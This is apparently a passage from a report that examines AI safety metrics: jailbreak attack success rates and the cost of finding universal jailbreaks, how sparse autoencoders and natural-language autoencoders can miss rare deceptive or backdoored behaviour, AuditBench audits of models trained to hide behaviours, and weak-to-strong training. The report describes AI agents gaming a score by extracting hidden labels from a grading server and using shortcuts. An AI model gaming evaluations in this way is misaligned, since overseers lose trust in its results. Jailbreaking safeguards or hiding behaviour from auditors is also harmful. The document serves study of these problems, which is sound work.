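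Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and its own results show how quickly a perfect score can go out of date. Claude Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning, withstood every attack in the computer-use test, even after 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate against the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, without additional safeguards. The new model may have been weaker or the attacks stronger, but the earlier success rate of zero did not predict either.

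Tests can also be harder on a model than real attacks. Anthropic points out that its automated attacker practises on the test scenarios and has unlimited attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every attempt. In the coding tests of Opus 5, however, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, so an attacker with direct access to Opus 5 might have done better.

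A developer can make the statistics better reflect the real threat by having a red team search for weaknesses as a real attacker would and counting each whole campaign as one trial. If 3,000 such campaigns all failed, the probability that a similar attacker's campaign would succeed would be below about 0.1%. The result wouldn't cover more skilled or more patient attackers, so the developer would also need evidence that its red team is at least as skilled and patient as the attackers it represents.

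## What red-team tests show about attack success rates

Whether a red team makes single attempts or runs whole campaigns, its attack success rate depends on which requests it tries, how hard it works and what counts as a success. These choices can change the rate severalfold for the same model.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has no definite value until the tester specifies which answers count as harmful, which requests attackers are likely to make, and what the attackers know and can do. Comparing two rates makes sense only if both tests estimate the same probability and measure it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues find that some well-cited jailbreak studies compare rates that estimate different probabilities, which is like comparing two-year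 survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

### Requests, effort and graders

Attacks succeed much more often on some harmful requests than on others. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked an open model with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, using several safeguards and repeated runs. The choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. A tester could therefore raise the success rate substantially by replacing hard requests with easy ones, without changing the model or the attack.

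Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's effort, much more for some models than for others. Cisco tested 15 models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks in which the attacker could continue the conversation after a refusal. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% for single prompts to 73% for conversations. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest rates for single prompts, in the low single digits, but 11% to 16% of conversations succeeded. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate for conversations, about 8%, so a buyer who looked only at single prompts would have passed over the model that best resisted persistent attackers.

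Attack success rates also depend on a model's settings. Conversational attacks succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and roughly half as often with its reasoning mode on.

The third influence is the grader, the person or program that judges whether an answer is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading software.

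Wan and colleagues had eight automated graders judge the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. The attack success rate for one of the models, Llama-3, was 1.9% according to one grader, 7.7% according to another, and 5.0% according to a human who read the same answers. The first grader missed most of the successful requests for fake news and fake reviews. The second counted 32 refusals as harmful answers, mostly refusals to explain bombs and other weapons. The two graders also disagreed about which model was safer, although the difference the first one found could be due to chance.

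A single grader can produce different attack success rates, depending on which scores count as successes. One grader scored answers from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did. The same answers could meet or break a developer's promise to keep the rate below 2%, depending on the grader and the cutoff.

### Seven safeguards and a grader that refused

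Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader was itself a language model trained to avoid harmful material, and it refused to score 240 of about 8,000 answers. A second grader from a different developer classed 167 of those 240 as successful attacks. Counting the refusals as safe answers would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for nearly every safeguard. This error is especially bad because it tends to count the most harmful answers as safe.

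The main experiment, published in August 2026, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, a small open model from 2023. An automated attacker that knew about each safeguard searched for ways past it. Without safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded. Five of the safeguards made no measurable difference, and a sixth lowered the rate to 65%. Only the seventh, a separate guard model that screens prompts and answers, lowered it substantially, to 3%.

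A different automated attacker got past the guard model 19% of the time, up from 3%, with about a thirtieth of the search budget. It succeeded only 22% of the time against Vicuna with no safeguards, so the guard model seems to have done little to stop it. If the target value had been 5%, the safeguard would have passed the first test and failed the second.

The six weaker safeguards were less effective together than their separate results suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated that attacks would defeat all six for 47% of the requests, but when they attacked the six together, the rate was 57%. Adding the guard model reduced the rate to 2%.

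But the full set of seven also refused 83% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, while the bare model refused 8%. The full set refused all but two of another sample of 400 harmless requests. A developer could therefore meet a very strict target for attack success with an assistant that hardly anyone could use, so a sensible target also needs a limit on false refusals. The experiment used small, old models, so the figures may not carry over to today's commercial systems, but attack success rates probably still depend on the attacker and the grader.

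### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), which compares four leading commercial models using the same requests, attacks and grader. The requests concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The attacks are combinations drawn from 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

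Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers tested in stages. Each attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both stages were then tested on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one of the five domains.

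| | Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost to find one by random search | $58 | $278 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the tests found a total of 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert's skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of random attacks, even though the expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model.

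The costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues give a lower bound, using the same reasoning as for a clean test. If a universal jailbreak of this kind exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker who searched as they did would have to spend more than $14,200 to find it. The true cost could be far higher, or no such jailbreak may exist.

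The totals don't show how results differed by domain, which matters to anyone worried mainly about epidemics. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that an attack costing $58 got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. But in Timm and colleagues' own breakdown, random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5. On this test, a regulator concerned only with biological weapons would have no reason to rank Grok 4.5 below Claude Fable 5.

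Some of those zeros may be due to grader errors. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgements of 600 answers. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% cutoff. Timm and colleagues say the misses don't change the ranking of the models. That is plausible because the models are far apart overall, but it is less reassuring for a single domain where every model scored zero.

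Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that nobody should treat the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, and Timm and colleagues don't claim that they are one. Failing a test that leaves out many kinds of attack is good evidence that a model is unsafe, but passing it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### What the 75% cutoff rests on

Timm and colleagues chose a high cutoff, 75%, to keep noise out of the results. Experts disagreed about whether some of the chemical and explosives requests were clearly harmful, and at that cutoff a few doubtful requests don't determine whether a jailbreak counts as universal. The researchers also found that the models' ranking by estimated cost stays the same for any cutoff between 60% and 90%.

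This is a good defence of the ranking, but it doesn't establish that a jailbreak becomes dangerous at 75%. Two jailbreaks that each work on 60% of requests don't count as universal, but if they fail independently, an attacker who tries both will get 84% of requests answered. Someone who needs a single piece of working attack code might manage with a jailbreak that works on one request in ten. But a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests may be useless to a novice whose project depends on an answer it can't get.

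Deriving a cutoff from a threat model requires estimating how much uplift an attacker gets from a given share of the answers. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and on topic, but they didn't directly assess how accurate the answers were or how much they would help an attacker. They cite research suggesting that jailbreaks reduce a model's ability less as models improve, so it would be unwise to assume the answers are poor.

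Timm and colleagues' estimated cost of a jailbreak also falls as the reliability cutoff rises, partly because confirming a very high success rate takes fewer trials. This is odd, because one would expect an attacker to pay more for a more reliable jailbreak.

### A bar set by what competitors already do

Timm and colleagues published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. The standard requires a developer to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably gets useful answers about weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. They consider this fair because publicly described defences that several competitors already use are enough to meet it. They think a developer should improve its safeguards if any universal jailbreak works in such severe domains, so the target value on their test is in effect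 zero.

The Minimal Standard is unusually concrete for this field. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, or how much stronger they should become as models become more capable. The Minimal Standard partly answers the first question but not the second. It sets the same bar for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic as for one that couldn't, because it is based on existing defences, not on how much harm is acceptable.

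The Minimal Standard compares every model with the best safeguards in use, so the requirement can rise whenever one developer improves its safeguards. But if the best safeguards are inadequate, a model can pass and still pose an unacceptable risk.

Timm and colleagues write that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model", because the standard leaves out some jailbreaks, some kinds of harm and every failure other than misuse. It also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. They say these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models but cost too much to run at this scale. Cisco's results suggest this omission is serious, since the success rate against Claude models rose severalfold once attackers could adapt. Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it, because it means somebody can break the model with techniques that other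 developers already block.

The leaderboard also shows a problem that no developer can solve alone, because an attacker can turn to Grok 4.5 if Claude Fable 5 refuses. If both models would be equally useful for the attack, total risk depends more on the money and time needed to get past the weaker safeguards than on the strength of the better ones.

### Effort or rate

Attacker effort, measured in hours or dollars, is easier to compare with a threat model than a success rate is, because threat models already describe attackers by what they can spend. The novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' threat model has less than $30,000 and is willing to spend more than two weeks. That novice could afford a jailbreak that costs $58 to find. The finding that 6% of random attacks on Grok 4.5 are universal jailbreaks can't be compared with the novice's budget until someone works out what each attempt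 costs.

By the same comparison, FAR.AI's search did not show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are safe from this novice. The lower bound of $14,200 is less than half of the novice's $30,000 budget, and raising the bound to $30,000 would require a longer search that also failed.

Success rates also stop distinguishing between models when experts can break all of them. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a 100% success rate across all systems, but the time needed to find a jailbreak ranged from minutes to hours. A table of success rates would not show that an attacker who gives up after an hour would get past only some of these models.

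Effort is harder to measure than it looks, because the answer depends on whom the tester imagines making it. Timm and colleagues' work gives three very different costs for a universal jailbreak in cyberattacks on Grok 4.5:

| How the cost is calculated | Cost |
|---|---|
| Money spent on random search, divided by jailbreaks found | $24 |
| Expected spending of an attacker who needs only one, tries each candidate briefly and fully tests the promising ones | $206 |
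| Expected spending of an attacker who fully tests every candidate | $954 |

The lowest figure spreads the cost over many jailbreaks, some of which are near-copies of one another. The $206 estimate is better for a threat model, since a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would presumably stop after finding it. All three figures count only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time or the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. An amateur starting from nothing would need more effort, so Timm and colleagues present the dollar figures as a relative measure for attackers without their tools, not as a price.

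The total hours spent on red teaming also don't show how long one determined attacker would need. Three hundred people trying for ten hours each and ten people trying for 300 hours each both spend 3,000 hours, but only the second test gives much evidence about an attacker willing to work for two months. Anthropic, for example, tested an early version of its classifiers, programs that screen for harmful requests and answers, in what it described as thousands of hours of red teaming. It has used such classifiers in its products since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences for the strong results of the best models.

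Attack success rates are more useful when the attacker has only a few chances. Someone who plants a prompt injection in a web page, for example, may get only one attempt at each AI agent that reads the page. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's tracker of such attacks, which measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Stating the number of attempts makes these rates much easier to interpret.

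A developer worried about novices could report the share of red-team members who get a full set of harmful requests answered within two months and on a novice's budget. If the red team were only as skilled as a novice, that share would be a direct estimate of the breach probability.

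## Explained variance and what it leaves unexplained

Red-team tests catch only the harmful behaviour that testers provoke. Interpretability researchers look for harmful tendencies inside the model, including ones that no test has revealed. Explained variance is a standard measure of how much their tools capture.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. Many researchers believe that models can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across the whole list, and using only a few concepts at a time.

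A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to find these directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as a sum:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant and each d is the direction of one feature. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x and penalises using many features at once. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

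*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) described three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 active features per token. The largest had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The team also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading too much into them, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

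About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. A feature for something that comes up less than once in ten million tokens would probably look dead too.

### The two percentages

Explained variance compares the autoencoder's error with the error of always guessing the average activations, x̄:

Explained variance = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

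A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0%. Some software calculates the ratio for each token first and then averages the ratios, which gives a different result. Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, first calculated a score of 80% for one method, then corrected it to 72%. Most of the difference came from switching between these definitions.

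The share of loss recovered measures how much the error matters to the model. Loss is the model's error in predicting the next token. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the reconstruction, let the model carry on, and compare the loss with what happens when they set the layer to zero:

Loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

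Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Setting a layer to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor autoencoder reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when the layer is set to zero, and is 2.18 with the reconstruction. The share of loss recovered is then 98.2%. Compared with a less damaged model with a loss of 4, the same reconstruction would recover only 91%.

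The compute figure is easier to connect to risk. If a dangerous ability appears only in models trained with more than a tenth of GPT-4's compute, it may depend on the part of the activations that the autoencoder drops. But nobody has said whether 10% or 50% would be enough for any deployment.

A larger autoencoder may still leave some variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues could predict the error from the autoencoder's size much better when they assumed that some error would remain at any size. They also point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, which would reveal nothing about the model.

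### A behaviour on one input in a million

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 and the autoencoder's average squared error is 30, so it explains 70% of the variance. On one input in a million, the model also runs a harmful routine that shifts its activations by a squared distance of 100, and the autoencoder misses this shift completely. The miss adds 0.0001 to the average error. An autoencoder that captured the routine perfectly would explain 70.0001%.

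The loss is just as insensitive. Suppose that on this one input the reconstruction does as badly as zeros, giving a loss of 12 instead of 2. The average loss rises by 0.00001, which lowers the share recovered by 0.0001 percentage points. A researcher who calculates either percentage from 100,000 inputs has a 90% chance of not including the routine.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar bias in an experiment where they knew the true features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, the most common active in about one of every 16 samples and the rarest in about one of every 300,000. They then trained four leading kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features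 they found were among the most common.

### Simple methods that also score well

Heimersheim compared autoencoders with clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with its group's average. With 4,000 to 16,000 groups, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance in two layers of a small language model. Basic autoencoders did about as well as a slightly improved version of clustering, though better autoencoders often exceed 90%. This was an informal weekend experiment, and Heimersheim considers the result neither for nor against autoencoders. But it is evidence against a target of, say, 70%, because a developer could meet that target on this model with clustering alone.

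Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or kept them close to random:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of the features (automated rating) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
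| Making precise edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is a little less damning than it looks, because in the mildest version each direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. But the scores are so close that a developer couldn't use any of these measures to show that an autoencoder had found the model's real concepts.

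### Detecting harmful intent

A more practical test is whether autoencoders help with a useful task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the raw activations. The task was to recognise prompts with harmful intent, including ones disguised by jailbreaks that the detector had never seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

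Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Detectors that used about 20 features fitted the training examples but still did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction to see what the unexplained part contained. The score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent that mattered mainly for new disguises, which are the most important for a safeguard to catch.

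These results match those of Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they added autoencoder-based classifiers to a set of standard methods and, for each of 113 classification tasks, chose the method that performed best on validation data. They chose an autoencoder-based classifier for 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

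Partly because of such results, the DeepMind team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it found autoencoders useful for checking data. For example, one feature showed that the harmless training prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have learned to rely on question marks.

Sam Marks of Anthropic objects that the probing tests don't show whether an autoencoder has captured everything. He argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better classifiers than a probe trained directly for the task. The DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggests the autoencoders failed to find the right concepts. Marks is probably right that the tests can't measure completeness, but a developer who needs to detect harmful prompts today should still use the probe. Autoencoders are still used to explore models,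 and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool.

### Would explaining 99.9% be enough?

Some alignment researchers think that explaining a much higher percentage of the loss would be strong evidence of safety. They argue that if a model had learned to deceive its developers, it would probably reason about whether to do so on a fairly large share of inputs. Anyone who could explain 99.9% of the loss in terms that humans understand would then probably have explained that reasoning too.

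Critics reply with the example of a dangerous AI system that acts as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to seize power. The explanation "it is a helpful assistant" accounts for 100% of the system's loss on ordinary text but omits the behavior that makes it dangerous. They conclude that the percentage explained can guarantee safety only if it is 100% on every possible input.

The defenders have a good answer to this example, because they want to explain how the model works inside as well as what it outputs. They would test the explanation with a method such as causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable and checks whether the model's performance changes. But they concede that the remaining 0.1% might contain what matters. Somebody could also have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers and that normal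 training would never have produced.

The disagreement turns largely on how often the dangerous reasoning happens and how much it affects the model's predictions. An explanation can leave out a mechanism and still reach its target if the mechanism's frequency, multiplied by the share of loss recovery that depends on it when it is active, is smaller than the permitted gap. Some invented cases:

| Mechanism is active on | Share of loss recovery that depends on it when active | Loss recovered must exceed |
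|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 20% | 99.8% |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 10% | 99.99% |
| 1 input in a million | 100% | 99.9999% |

A target of 99.9% would therefore catch the mechanism in the first row and miss the other two. The 98.2% for GPT-4 would miss all three. If a deceptive model makes the same predictions as an honest one on ordinary inputs, leaving the deception out of the explanation might not increase the loss.

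For any percentage of explained variance to be enough, a developer would need to know that the dangerous mechanism is active on at least a certain fraction of the test inputs, and that leaving it out would measurably increase the loss. Nobody can currently establish that minimum fraction, because a model that is hiding something may do so only in situations the developer hasn't thought to test. Someone would also have to understand the part that the tool explains, which takes a lot of reading when an autoencoder has millions of features.

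Marks thinks many people were counting on "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on a complete and accurate account of the model. He doubts that such an account would be much more valuable than a rough one, and says that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should already be useful. If he is right, researchers should measure what rough accounts help people do.

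### Explanations in sentences

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so researchers can calculate explained variance for these tools as well.

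The descriptions contain some information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a test on a model that was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

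A description can rebuild the activations well and still contain false claims. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that nothing in the training forces the descriptions to be faithful, yet the rebuilding score is still the main criterion users apply. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model scored true descriptions above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activations with one to four false claims, the true one scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who wants to know whether a model planned to deceive someone needs to make this second kind of distinction.

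Longer training can improve the rebuilding score while making the tool worse. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested descriptions of a small model's activations on a range of tasks, such as identifying the mathematical technique the model used for an answer. All the scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the rebuilding score kept improving, but the scores for mathematics and for dating old books fell. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a description could score well on rebuilding by repeating the original text, so training may remove facts that would help an auditor but do little for rebuilding.

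They also suggest that some answers may not be in the activations. Neither longer training nor a better design improved their tool's ability to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a model's mistake. If the activations don't contain the answer, even a tool that explained 100% of their variance couldn't find it.

### Finding a planted flaw

Researchers can avoid these problems by planting a flaw in a model and measuring how often an auditor finds it. According to the abstract by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, republished by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), AI agents using the team's tool beat other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

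In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a larger scale. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used another language model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without needing access to activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and one technique that modified activations to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

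A developer can use an audit's success rate to calculate risk, because it gives the probability of missing a flaw, which explained variance does not. Suppose one new model in 50 has a dangerous hidden tendency, and society would accept one such model in every 5,000 releases. The audit can then miss at most 1% of these tendencies, so its target success rate is 99%. With a 58% success rate, about one release in 120 would have a dangerous tendency that the audit missed.

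The inputs to this calculation are as uncertain as those for misuse. Nobody knows how many models have dangerous tendencies, and success on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, but it offered little improvement over chatting on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

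Repeating an audit would help less than the average detection rate suggests, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. With chat alone, the agent identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If audits were independent, six in a row would all miss the deference about 16% of the time.

A target for finding flaws should come with a limit on false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the results can't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model. An auditor who reports ten suspicions about every model might find most real flaws, but the developer would have no good way to decide which models to hold back.

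## Gap recovered when weak supervisors train stronger models

Auditors look for flaws in a model after training. Other researchers study whether people can train a model well when they can't reliably judge its work. Developers train today's assistants partly on human ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, its human supervisors may not be able to tell whether the code is safe to run.

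At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by letting a small model play the part of the human supervisor. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers and measure its accuracy.
2. Have the weak supervisor label new examples, which it does with some mistakes.
3. Train a large model, the strong student, on those labels and measure its accuracy against the correct answers.
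4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, serves as an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The metric compares the three accuracies:

Gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0%, and one that matched the ceiling would score 100%.

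A student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from huge amounts of text in pretraining. The supervisor's labels only have to show it which task to do. The student tends to ignore the supervisor's mistakes if they follow no pattern it can learn.

### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

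| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the supervisor's labels | With the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as answering science questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0% with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were closer in size | Higher, especially for the largest students |
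| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points higher |

For the language tasks, the team changed the training objective to favour the student's confident answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With this change, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when its supervisor was about as good as GPT-2. For chess, the team used a chain of models in which each one labelled data for a slightly larger one. For the preference task, the models first trained on the conversations without ratings. No method worked on every task. The chain of models, for example, helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

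The preference task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

### AI agents that worked on the score

Later researchers tried to improve the supervisor's output. For instance, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) compares a weak model before and after its own alignment training and uses the difference to generate cleaner examples for the student. It reports consistent gains across model families.

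The largest published jump came in 2026, in Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). Two team members first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat answers, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same data. They devised and ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum, while a remote server held the correct answers and returned a gap-recovered score for each submission. After five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, their best method recovered 97%.

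Both models were small. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had 4 billion.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct and told the student to choose it. On a coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct labels from the server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

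Disqualifying cheats doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agents could submit as often as they liked, trying many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test data in effect became part of the search, so the 97% probably somewhat overestimates how well the method would do on new chat data.

### Whether the gains carried over

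The team tried the two best methods on other tasks, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding, which was still double the best human-tuned result. The second-best recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on coding. That method relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code.

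The gains did not carry over to a large commercial model. When the team adapted one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. If Wen and colleagues are right, the method tried on Sonnet 4 was not the one that had recovered 97%. The team suspects the failure came from its simple way of reading the large model's preferences and doesn't consider it fundamental. The team may be right, since it tested only one idea.

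In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give another reason why a score may not transfer. They tested hundreds of pretraining snapshots of language models and found that students beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. In their mathematical model, the student improves at first, then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's systematic errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training the student too long on weak labels.

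A student can also do well on data like its training data and badly elsewhere, or the reverse. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students to predict which answers people find more helpful or less harmful, then tested them on other datasets for the same trait. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on the harmlessness dataset it was trained on but scored 0.39 points below its supervisor on another. A different student recovered −1,315.4% of the gap on its own dataset but beat its supervisor by 5.49 points on another.

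Such absurd percentages arise when the supervisor scores almost as high as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling 70.1% and the student 71.5%, the gap recovered is 1,500%, although the student improved by only 1.5 points. Le and colleagues therefore also report plain differences in accuracy, including the student's gain on new data minus any loss on the original data. They propose a training method that keeps the student's internal activations close to what they were before training. This method did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained with it still did worse than its supervisor on a new dataset.

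### Why full recovery does not show safety

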